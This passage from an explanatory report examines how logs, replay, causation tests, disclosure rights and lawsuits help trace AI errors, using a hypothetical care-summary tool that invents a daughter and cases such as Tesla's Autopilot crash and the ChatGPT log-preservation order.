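| 10 March 2028 | The tool invents a daughter in a summary | The system creates the log |
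| 10 September 2028 | The six-month minimum ends | The town and the provider delete the log |
| 10 October 2028 | A panel relies on the summary and ends the client's home help | Only the edited summary and the documentation remain |
| 10 December 2028 | A doctor links the client's weight loss to missed meals, and she complains | The log has been gone for three months |
| 10 January 2038 | The ten years for documentation end | The provider may discard the documentation |

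In December, an authority could still read how the provider designed and tested the tool, but it could not tell from those documents whether the tool's output on 10 March included the sentence about the daughter. Nobody broke the six-month rule, and nobody had a reason to save the log in September because the panel had not yet met.

The town might still have broken the law, because the retention period must suit the system's purpose as well as last at least six months. A panel that relies on seven-month-old summaries arguably needs the logs for at least seven months. But the Act doesn't state this, and a town that wanted to save money could reasonably cite the six-month minimum.

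An official order to preserve the records would probably come too late, because an order in December could not restore a log deleted in September. The amended Act lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, order companies to retain data and documents, but only for systems it supervises directly. If the tool had gone on sale in November 2027 with the same design, the town would have had no duty under the Act to keep the March log.

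Mahale proposes keeping the log for as long as the documentation. Ten years would cover nearly any complaint, but the town would also have to store a recording made in somebody's home for that long. California's rule for AI-drafted police reports, which requires the first draft to be kept as long as the final report, is a better model for text. The town could keep the first draft, the model version and the approvals for as long as the summary stays in the case file, since the summary can cause harm throughout that time. It could delete the recording, which is more intrusive, after 18 months (September 2029 in this example).

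### The costs of keeping more

Storage is a weak objection to logging most of these fields. Compressed speech takes about 14 megabytes an hour, so a council that records 20,000 one-hour visits a year would need roughly 290 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The main exception is the model's probability for every word it could have written at each point, which Mahale proposes recording to make reruns more precise. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, a 500-token summary would need 100 megabytes. Mahale expects organisations to drop this requirement first, and says reruns would still be possible without it. These judgements about storage come from reasoning, because no provider has yet tried to meet the specification.

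Finding the relevant entries may be harder than storing them. Ojewale and colleagues warn that a busy system can generate millions of records, and that people need good software to search and summarise them. Their small open-source library shows that developers can add such logging to existing software, but they leave it to future studies to find out how auditors and regulators would use the records.

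Privacy is a more serious objection. The amended AI Act states that EU data-protection law applies to personal data processed under it, and that law generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. A town therefore can't use the logging duty to justify keeping everything. Mahale acknowledges this problem with ten-year retention but does not resolve it.

Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging as little personal content as possible and redacting the rest. That advice suits a log of software updates better than a log of case notes. In the social care case, the false statement is about the client's family, so software that removed family details from the log would also remove the evidence. The town could instead encrypt the full text, open it only for a recorded complaint or safety review, and log every access. This would better protect both the client's privacy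 and her ability to prove the error.

Employers can also use logs to monitor staff. An entry showing that the clerk accepted a summary after 40 seconds might help explain how the daughter got through. A manager could use the same entries to rank clerks by speed, and clerks who knew this might rush their checks or leave summaries open to look careful. Ojewale and colleagues insist that logging should not legitimise surveillance of workers. To prevent such surveillance, an employer would need to ban using these entries in performance reviews, since restricting access alone wouldn't stop a manager who has permission to see them.

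Firms may also fear creating evidence against themselves. Axon had a similar reason for not storing Draft One's original drafts, though it was worried for its customers. The fear is reasonable, because a full log of the home visit would show that the provider's tool invented the daughter. But if the clerk had pasted the sentence from another client's file, the same log would clear the provider.

A provider must choose what to log before it knows which kind of dispute it will face. If it expects its own tool to be at fault in most disputes, keeping fewer records is commercially safer, though it makes faults harder to find and fix. The council can best influence that choice before it buys the tool, by specifying in the contract what the provider must log and how long it must keep the records.

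## Finding the cause in a complete log

Even if a provider logs everything an investigator could want, someone still has to work out which entry led to the error. Researchers have measured how well people and AI models do this, mostly using logs from AI agents that research questions or fix software. These agents fail often and produce long logs.

### Reading a full trace

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called TraceElephant from three agent systems. Two of the systems answered research questions and the third fixed software bugs. Of 380 runs, 220 failed. For each run, they saved the system's design and the inputs, outputs and tool use of every component, such as a planner, a web browser or a code editor.

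Three people with at least a year's experience of debugging such systems then labelled each failure. They looked for the component responsible and for the decisive step, meaning the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. On their independent first attempts, their agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. These figures are Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

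so experts with complete logs still disagreed about the step 36% as much as people labelling at random would. They discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, and the agreed labels became the right answers for the test.

Chen and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to find the component and the step. They gave it the correct answer to each task, or the software's test results, and varied how much of the log it could read.

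| What the model could use | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and a description of the task and system | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace and replay | 67% | 33% |

Without the correct answer, the figures were 59% and 26% with the full trace, and replay raised them to 61% and 28%. Investigators of a real error often have something like the correct answer, as in the social care case, where the client knows she has no daughter.

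The full trace raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points for the component and the step. But accuracy on the step started much lower, so its relative gain was 76%, compared with 22% for the component. This is because a component can often be identified from its role, without knowing its inputs. If a run failed because of a bad web search, the browsing component is an obvious candidate. But it may have searched a dozen times, and choosing among those searches requires knowing what information it had each time. Suppose it searched for the wrong year at step 9. The mistake began there if its instructions gave the right year, but if the planner had passed on the wrong year at step 4, the search repeated an earlier mistake. The outputs alone may not be enough to distinguish these cases.

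A 30% success rate is still far better than guessing. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the logs from two of the three systems average 25 steps, so a random guess in a log of that length would be right 4% of the time. But an investigator who relied on the model's answer would blame the wrong step more than twice as often as the right one.

Early mistakes were particularly hard to find in one of the systems, Magentic-One, where a coordinator directs a fixed team of agents. The model found the mistaken step in 8% of cases when it fell in the first third of the run and 52% when it fell in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may cause no visible trouble until later steps fail.

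Replay added only three points. For up to three suspected steps, the method reran the system with an instruction that steered the component away from the supposed mistake, then checked whether the next three steps improved. Chen and colleagues checked only three steps because later steps add random variation, and because many failures came from the system's design, so correcting one step might not have rescued the run. A successful check is therefore evidence that the step was faulty, but it doesn't show that the task would have succeeded without the fault.

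### Results since April 2026

TraceElephant appeared in April 2026, but many newer methods use an older benchmark, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs, with logs of what the agents wrote but not everything they received. Chen and colleagues concluded that in at least 21% of those runs, developers could not reliably find the cause from the logs. Du and Chen report that when Who&When came out in 2025, the best methods found the exact step that caused the failure in 14.2% of cases.

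Several methods from October and November 2026 do much better. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) traces handoffs and repeated details back from the final result, so that the model closely reads only the steps that seem to have contributed. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) has a model map how a mistake spread, then judge which repair would have prevented the failure, without rerunning anything. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply gave the logs to recent commercial models.

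Two other groups each tested one method on both natural failures and runs with planted mistakes. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model to rank steps by their wording. *VERSE* (2026) describes a system for improving AI agents, with a component that diagnoses failed runs.

| Method | Failures examined | Model | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, short logs | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% |
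| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, long logs | Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, short logs | GPT-4o | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, long logs | GPT-4o | 32.8% |
| Luo and colleagues | Who&When, all logs | GLM-5.3-Flash | 46.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | Who&When, all logs | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | LongRCA, averaging 156 steps | GLM-5.3-Flash | 23.6% |
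| Duan and colleagues | TraceElephant, natural failures | Small trained ranker | 27.1% |
| Duan and colleagues | Who&When Pro, planted mistakes | Small trained ranker | 90.9% |
| *VERSE* | 208 natural failures with human labels | Its own diagnostic component | 22.6% |
| *VERSE* | 1,354 runs with one planted mistake | Its own diagnostic component | 36.9% |

Accuracy on Who&When has roughly tripled, but the rows are not a ranking because the test conditions differed. Luo and colleagues supplied the correct answers for Who&When, while Liao and colleagues did not. Zheng and colleagues' percentages imply only 63 short and 28 long test logs, so a single long log changes their long-log result by 3.6 points. Duan and colleagues' ranker did worse on TraceElephant than GPT-4o had with the full trace, but the ranker saw at most 800 characters of each step and did not have the answers. A current language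 model would probably do better than either the ranker or GPT-4o.

A provider that tests its diagnostic tool only on planted mistakes will probably overestimate how well the tool works in a real dispute. A planted mistake has a known location and may be worded differently from the steps around it, whereas a natural failure can result from several mediocre decisions.

A tool can also score well by learning where in a log mistakes usually occur. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confound in these tests, and reports accuracy as a gain over guessing from position alone. A tool that relies on position would be little help with an unusual failure, and a court would have good reason to reject its answer.

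A shortlist may be more useful to a human investigator than a single answer. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, trained a small model whose first choice was the decisive step in 29.6% of the short Who&When logs and 23.0% of the long ones. When they tuned it to list three candidate steps, the list included the decisive step in 64.8% of the short logs and 35.1% of the long ones. An investigator could then examine those three steps closely, although in most long logs all three would be wrong.

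### Which step counts as the cause

Better tools won't remove all the disagreement, because people can reasonably define the cause differently. Who&When defines it as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. TraceElephant instead chooses the later step if a component there was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it.

An investigator of the social care case who used the Who&When rule would probably choose the moment when the tool wrote about a daughter. If the council had made the clerk responsible for checking summaries, an investigator who applied the TraceElephant rule to the same log would choose the moment when the clerk accepted the summary.

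Mahale shows that the answer can also depend on how a step's effect is measured. The demonstration uses an artificial chain of four steps, each producing a 0 or a 1.

1. An idle step picks a number at random, and nothing depends on it.
2. A retrieval step picks a number at random, standing in for a search that could return either of two results.
3. Another idle step picks a number at random.
4. An execution step copies the retrieval step's number 90% of the time and picks the opposite number 10% of the time.

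The outcome is the average of the retrieval and execution numbers. In the recorded run both were 1, so the outcome was 1. To measure a step's effect, an investigator reruns that step many times, then subtracts the recorded outcome from the average of the new outcomes.

The result of rerunning a step depends on what happens to the later steps. Suppose they are all rerun too. If the investigator reruns the retrieval step, its number and the execution number both average 0.5, so the effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. Rerunning the idle step before it also gives an average outcome of 0.5 and an effect of −0.50, but only because the retrieval step is rerun too.

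The investigator can instead reuse the recorded randomness for every later step. Rerunning the idle step then leaves the retrieval step's choice unchanged, so the outcome stays at 1 and the idle step's effect is zero.

| Step | Effect if later steps choose afresh | Effect if later randomness stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| First idle step | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 |
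| Execution | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Fixing the randomness separates the idle steps from the ones that matter in this run, but it fails in about one run in ten, when the recorded randomness makes the execution step pick the opposite number from the retrieval step. The outcome is then 0.5 whether the retrieval step picks 1 and the execution step picks 0, or the reverse. Changing the retrieval step makes no difference, so it gets a score of zero, just like the idle steps.

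The retrieval step still affects the outcome in those runs, but its direct effect and its effect through the execution step cancel out. An investigator could detect this by holding the execution step's number at its recorded value and changing the retrieval step, which would then move the average outcome by 0.25.

The exact cancellation depends on the two numbers having equal weight in the outcome, and Mahale found none when the weights differed. Partial cancellation still seems plausible in real systems. Mahale gives the example of a retrieved document that directly supports approving an application but also causes a later check to raise a warning.

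Two defensible definitions of the cause also gave different answers on this chain. Shah's definition is the latest step with a detectable effect, roughly where the outcome became settled. It gave the execution step in all 60 of Mahale's test runs. The other definition is the step with the largest effect when the later randomness stays fixed, and it gave the retrieval step in 52 of those runs. An expert who names a cause in a dispute therefore needs to state which definition they used. Mahale's chain doesn't show how often the two definitions would give different answers on a real system's logs.

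### The limits of replay

Measuring these effects requires rerunning the system, and a language model is hard to rerun exactly. In the test where 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs, all the outputs had the same first 102 tokens and then began to differ. Mahale notes that software designed to give the same result under any server load removed the variation, but that a different graphics processor or software version can bring it back. Du and Chen obtained exact replays by running downloadable models with fixed software, one replay at a time, on an otherwise idle server. For models that run on a provider's servers, they recommend repeating the replay many times and reporting a confidence interval.

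Failing to reproduce an error is therefore weak evidence that the tool didn't make it. If a tool invents a daughter in a share $p$ of its runs on a certain recording, the chance that $n$ independent reruns all miss the error is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If $p$, the chance that a single rerun produces a daughter, is 2%, fifty reruns have a 36% chance of never producing one. An investigator would need 149 reruns to reduce that chance below 5%. For the same reason, Microsoft's failure to reproduce the invented football match that the Birmingham police force cited doesn't show that Copilot never produced it.

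The model may also have been retired by the time anyone investigates. If the provider replaced it in June, replaying the recording in November would test its successor, which may not make the same mistake. A council that reaches the model through the provider's servers cannot keep its own copy, so a contract that requires logs should also require the provider to keep the old version available.

Changed data causes a similar problem, so the replay needs the client's earlier notes as they stood in March. Otherwise both the notes and the suspected step differ from the original run, and the investigator cannot tell which one altered the result.

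An investigator who can't replay a run can read the reasoning the model logged before it answered, but this is weak evidence of what caused the output. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

A person's decision cannot be replayed at all. The clerk who accepted the summary in March now knows about the daughter and can't reread it without that knowledge. The council could show the summary to other clerks and count how many notice the error, but that would measure how easy the error is to miss, not what this clerk would have done with a correct draft.

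### Whether the person would have erred alone

The basic legal test of causation, the but-for test, is whether the harm would have happened without a particular act. The first part of the answer is easy for the invented daughter. A clerk writing up the visit from the recording would have had no reason to mention a daughter, so unless the sentence came from another client's file, it would almost certainly not exist without the tool.

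The test is much harder to apply when the AI makes a mistake that people also make. Suppose an emergency doctor examines a wrist X-ray, and an AI tool reports no fracture. The doctor agrees and sends the patient home with a broken wrist. A complete log contains the image, the tool's report, the doctor's acceptance and the time of each. It shows that the doctor accepted the tool's mistaken report, but not whether the doctor would have missed the fracture without the tool.

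The hospital could find out more by making the doctor record a reading before the tool's report appears.

| Doctor's first reading | Tool's report | Final reading | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | No fracture | No fracture | The tool talked the doctor out of a correct reading |
| No fracture | No fracture | No fracture | The doctor would have missed the fracture anyway |
| No fracture | Fracture | No fracture | The doctor overruled a correct report |

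Without the first reading, the top two rows look the same in the log. With it, both the patient and the doctor in the top row have good evidence that the tool caused the error, although the doctor may have been careless to rely on the tool.

The middle row depends on what the tool's report is compared with. If the hospital had not used the tool, the doctor would probably still have missed the fracture, so the report was not a but-for cause. But if the tool had correctly reported the fracture, the doctor might have looked again and found it. The provider would presumably argue for the first comparison and the patient for the second. A log cannot show which comparison is legally relevant.

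A first reading also doesn't reliably show what the doctor would have done without the tool. A doctor who knows that the tool will check the image next may look less carefully, which would make doctors seem worse without the tool than they are. The system must also lock the first reading before it displays the tool's report, or the doctor could change that reading afterwards.

Recording first readings takes time, so a hospital might do it only for a random sample of patients. The sample would show how often the tool changes correct readings into wrong ones. For a patient outside the sample, the hospital could only estimate the probability that the tool caused an error.

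The method suits decisions better than drafting, because nobody would write a police report or a visit summary by hand and then use a tool to write it again. The nearest equivalent is for the officer or clerk to make a few notes before seeing the draft. If a clerk had noted "lives alone, no family nearby" after the home visit, the council would know that the clerk had the facts right before the tool got them wrong.

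### When removing one cause changes nothing

The but-for test gives a strange answer when two causes are each enough to produce the harm. Suppose a neighbour had also written to the council, wrongly, that the client's family cooked all her meals. The panel would have ended her home help based on either the letter or the summary alone. Removing just one would not have changed the decision, so the test counts neither as a cause, even though the client lost her meals because of false information.

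Some legal scholars prefer the NESS test, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The summary, the panel's rules and the panel's decision to trust the file were together sufficient to end the home help. The summary was a necessary part of that set, so it counts as a cause. The same reasoning applies to the letter.

Du and Chen's system, Audita, uses a related method to grade causes. It looks for the smallest set of messages whose removal would have prevented the harm, if necessary while holding some other messages as they were. The grade is

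$$\rho = \frac{1}{\text{messages removed} + \text{messages held fixed}}$$

The client would have kept their home help only if both the summary and the letter had been removed, so each gets a grade of 1/2. These grades measure how closely the harm depended on each message. They are not shares of the blame and don't have to add up to one.

Audita first discards any message whose effect never reached the outcome. If the panel had voted on Monday and opened the summary on Tuesday, the sentence about the daughter would have been enough to end the home help but would have played no part in the decision. An investigator could know this only from a record of when the panel read the file.

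Failures to act are harder to find, because a log normally records only what happened. Audita needs a list of each participant's duties, and it treats a required action that nobody took as a possible cause. In the social care case, one such cause could be the clerk's failure to compare the summary with the recording.

Du and Chen tested the method on AI agents that worked together on school mathematics problems. In 95% to 98% of the harmful incidents, one agent made a mistake and another failed in its duty to catch it, so a label that names a single culprit would leave out one of them. Du and Chen found a similar pattern in Who&When, where in 58.7% of runs a coordinator or checker other than the labelled culprit stayed silent through the decisive mistake.

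The study also included 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault. Language models asked to find the culprit named somebody every time, even though the instructions allowed them to answer "none", whereas Audita named nobody in any of the accidents. An investigator who asks a chatbot who caused an error should therefore not treat a name in its answer as evidence that anyone was at fault.

Audita made no errors on the simulated accidents, but Du and Chen built those accidents around the kinds of causation that Audita was designed to recognise, and the simulator could rerun them exactly. On Who&When, whose logs can't be rerun, a reduced version of Audita found the right step in 32% of cases. The same language model, prompted directly, found it in 26% to 34% of cases, depending on the method.

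Even a correct account of the causes doesn't fully settle who is responsible. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, who was found culpable changed in about 70% of incidents. On the same log, the clerk would be at fault if the council required checks against the recording, but not if it asked only for corrections to names.

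## Getting the records: complaints and lawsuits

Tracing an error through a log requires having the log, and the person harmed by the error usually doesn't have it. It is held by the organisation that made the decision or the company that sold it the software, and its contents may embarrass either of them. To get it, the person harmed can complain to a regulator, ask for an explanation or sue.

### Complaints under New York's hiring law

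New York City has tested whether a duty to disclose AI use leads to complaints. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that screens job candidates or employees up for promotion. An independent auditor must test each tool every year for disparate impact, here meaning that it passes one sex or some racial groups at a much lower rate than others. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it will use the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced these rules since July 2023, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

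Few employers disclosed anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 12 had posted a notice. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers emailed to applicants. In a later and longer search that ran until November 2024, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

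Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so these figures don't show how often it is broken. The law applies only if the tool's score is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers could use identical software and only one would have to disclose it. *Null Compliance* reports that 23 of the 26 employers that answered written inquiries said the law didn't apply to them. Lawyers told Columbia News Service that other employers gave up the tools to avoid the audits (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024).

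The department received two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025, according to a New York State Comptroller audit summarised in RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line, and only 3 of their 12 calls reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

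Bad routing can't explain most of why there were so few complaints. If real callers got through as often as the auditors did, two complaints would represent about eight attempts. The auditors' twelve calls are a small sample, but even if only one call in twenty got through, there would have been about forty attempts in two years, in a city with millions of jobs.

A better explanation is that the candidates with the strongest grounds for complaint are those whose employer used a tool and told nobody, so they have no reason to suspect it. Candidates who receive a notice are probably dealing with an employer that is trying to comply. They have little to complain about, because the law requires employers to report disparate impact but does not forbid it. Since so few candidates were told, New York is a poor test of whether people complain once they know about AI. It is better evidence that a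 regulator who waits for complaints will not find out which employers have failed to disclose.

The department declined the Comptroller's recommendation to research why complaints were so rare, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It had found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) concludes that violations are often found only through this kind of structured review. But all 32 companies were known because they had published audits, so the review could not catch an employer that had published nothing.

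A rejected candidate would also learn little from a published audit, because it gives pass rates for groups, not the reason the tool turned down a particular person. Gerchick and colleagues also noticed employers and auditors posting each year's audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old one. The city keeps no public collection of audits, so a candidate who looks a year later may find only figures for a different period.

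Applicants have sometimes discovered automated screening without being notified of it. In a case against iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, an applicant who had been quickly rejected resubmitted the same résumé with a different birthdate and got an interview, according to Digiday's *What a landmark AI hiring bias lawsuit means for employers and candidates*. The company settled for $365,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The applicant had in effect rerun the screening without access to the system, which worked because the software applied a fixed age limit. One resubmission would prove very little about a tool that weighs hundreds of details.

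The city has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists who will help the department build cases. In October 2026 the department also proposed that companies with customer-service chatbots keep logs of every covered conversation for three years, six times the minimum in the EU AI Act. The proposal would not cover hiring tools. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) describes a separate bill that would let workers and consumers themselves sue over unlawful practices.

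### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets an affected person ask the deployer for an explanation without going through the regulator. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, except systems used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

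Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan and, when asked why, says that a scoring system gave the applicant 412 points, that the bank requires 450, and that a loan officer looked at the file and agreed with the score. This arguably satisfies Article 86, even though it doesn't reveal that the score was low because the software had matched the applicant with a stranger's unpaid debts. Mahale also reads the Article as covering the system's part in the procedure and the substance of the decision, but not how the system produced its output. An explanation can therefore omit the cause of an error. The applicant does learn that AI was involved and what score to dispute, which is more than most candidates in New York learned.

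Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, 16 months before the deferred logging duties start. Mahale's larger complaint is that until those duties start, outsiders can't check a deployer's explanation against a log, because deployers didn't have to keep one. Mahale doesn't claim that Article 86 itself requires a component-by-component account.

The dates are right, but the right to an explanation may be weaker during those months than Mahale suggests. The EU also deferred the section of the Act with the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Since Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, a bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The bank could also invoke Article 111(2), which exempts systems already on the market and for now covers every scoring system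 in use. Both of the bank's arguments are plausible on the text, and courts don't seem to have ruled on either.

However, Mahale did not analyse data-protection law, which already entitles some people to more than Article 86 does. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer had a right to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles used to turn personal data into that result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show them to the court or the regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. A borrower with a stranger's debts on file would have a good chance of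 discovering the mistake from such an explanation.

That ruling concerns decisions made entirely by automated means, so the bank in the example could say that its loan officer decided. But data-protection law lets people ask for a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, whoever made the decision. This may be the most useful right for the client in the social care case, because a first draft that mentions her invented daughter is personal data about her. She could ask for it without knowing that AI was involved. In Britain it is a crime to destroy data to avoid answering such a request. These rules don't help if the council deleted the draft before she asked, and data-protection law doesn't list what a log of an AI decision must contain.

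### Why the deployer often cannot explain

Even a deployer that wants to explain a result fully may be unable to. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the duty to explain often lacks the evidence. Its software commonly logs what goes into an outside AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, instructions, retrieved documents or thresholds behind a particular result. For the refused loan, the answers might be spread out like this.

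| Question about the refusal | Who probably has the answer |
|---|---|
| What score did the applicant get? | The bank and the provider |
| What score did the bank require? | The bank |
| Which version of the model calculated it? | The provider |
| Whose debts did the software count? | The provider, or the company that sold it the data |
| Why did the loan officer agree? | The bank, if the officer wrote it down |

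Article 86 gives the applicant a claim only against the bank, not against the provider, which can answer the questions that matter most here. Whether the provider has to help the bank depends largely on the contract between them.

New York also put its duties on the deployer and ran into the same difficulty. According to *Null Compliance*, most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors typically have direct access to the vendor's software and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access and what evidence to collect.

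There are still reasons to put the duty on the deployer. The applicant knows the bank and may never have heard of the provider. The bank also chose the cut-off and can change the decision. A law could keep the bank as the point of contact and require the provider to give it whatever it needs to answer the applicant. From December 2027, the AI Act will do something similar for regulators by letting them demand the logs under a provider's control. The Act doesn't give affected people that power.

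### How a lawsuit reaches the records

A lawsuit can produce records that a complaint or a request for an explanation will not. In American federal courts, the parties obtain evidence from each other before trial, in a stage called discovery. Each can demand relevant documents and data in the other's "possession, custody, or control", question witnesses under oath, and subpoena outsiders. A judge can refuse requests that would cost too much for what the case is worth.

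"Control" can include records that a party has a legal right to get from someone else. If the council's contract entitles it to the provider's logs, a litigant may be able to obtain them through the council. Without such a clause, the litigant has to seek the logs from the provider separately. English courts have comparable powers and can sometimes order disclosure before a claim starts or from a company that isn't being sued.

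Getting records through a lawsuit can be difficult because a court can dismiss a claim that doesn't set out enough facts to be plausible, and in a case about AI many of the facts are in the defendant's logs. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software, shows that a litigant can sometimes begin with very little evidence. According to National Law Review's *AI Employment Law*, Mobley had sent more than 150 applications through Workday's system without success, and concluded from one response that a bot had sent it. In 2024 the court let discrimination claims against Workday go ahead, on the theory that it was the employers' agent because they had handed their screening to it. This made the company that runs the software a party to the case, so the lawyers could ask it for its records without going through each employer.

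Other claimants never get the records. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies disputes over algorithms by how much evidence the complainant could see and how the case ended. Drivers whom Uber and Lyft removed from their apps got no evidence and no remedy, while the complainant in the iTutorGroup case had full access and the case ended in a settlement. Arbitration agreements kept the drivers out of court, which would have denied them both the evidence and a verdict, so the comparison doesn't show that access made the difference. An employer can also defeat a discrimination claim without the court ever deciding whether it used AI, as shown by two recent decisions discussed in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026).

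### When the duty to preserve begins

Discovery can only produce records that still exist. Under American federal law, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence once it should reasonably expect a lawsuit, which can be well before anyone files one. A letter threatening to sue usually triggers this duty, and a fatal accident may too. The party must then suspend any routine deletion that would destroy relevant records, which is called a litigation hold. If it doesn't, the court can impose penalties, and in some cases can assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable to that party.

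Before that moment, an organisation may generally delete records on its normal schedule unless another law requires it to keep them. So the duty would do nothing for the client who lost her home help, because the minimum period for keeping the March log ran out while she still had her meals and nobody at the council had reason to expect a claim.

Even when the harm comes sooner, a letter to the council alone may not be enough. American courts generally don't expect an outsider to preserve evidence for other people's lawsuits unless it gets a subpoena or has some other special reason to, so a provider that hasn't heard about the dispute will keep deleting its records. Someone who suspects an AI error should write to both the council and the provider, give the date and file number, and ask for the first draft, the log and the source recording. If either seems likely to delete the material anyway,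 a court can order it not to.

### The crash data that Tesla said it could not find

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla.

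A car with Autopilot records what its cameras and software were doing before a crash. In this case, that record was the best evidence of what the system had detected, but Tesla said it could not find the data. The plaintiffs' lawyers had a forensic copy of the contents of the car's Autopilot computer and took it to a hacker known as greentheonly, who had experience recovering data from damaged Teslas. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* quotes the *Washington Post*'s report that within minutes the hacker found the data, which had been marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received a copy moments after the crash.

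Tesla has denied hiding the data on purpose. The plaintiffs could use it at trial without proving otherwise. A file marked for deletion often stays on a device until something overwrites it, and the plaintiffs had a copy of the device. If the only copy had been on Tesla's servers, they would have had to accept Tesla's word or persuade a judge to order a deeper search.

Even with the data, the two sides still disagreed about what caused the crash. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla owed 33%, and added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in a ruling released in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal (2026). Tesla argues that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless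 drivers", as quoted by Stempel (2026) in *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*. In November, Tesla was still asking an appeals court to throw out the verdict, according to Curley (2026) in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

It is hard to say how much the recovered data contributed to the result, because the plaintiffs had other evidence and their case differed from earlier ones in ways unrelated to records. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, whereas the victims in Key Largo were bystanders. At the least, the data let both sides base their arguments about what the car had done on its own record rather than on a reconstruction.

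### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, mainly for using its articles without permission to build the models behind ChatGPT. It also complained that the models invented articles and attributed them to the newspaper. ChatGPT's logs could show how often it reproduced real articles for users or invented fake ones. But OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it. The *Times* and other publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their chats. If so, the surviving logs would understate the problem.

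On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including logs that users had asked it to delete and logs that privacy laws might require it to erase. The order didn't affect business customers with enterprise accounts or those whose agreements meant that OpenAI stored nothing. OpenAI objected that the order made it break its promises to a vast number of people who had no part in the dispute. Some users tried to intervene for the same reason, but Wang turned them down. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place.

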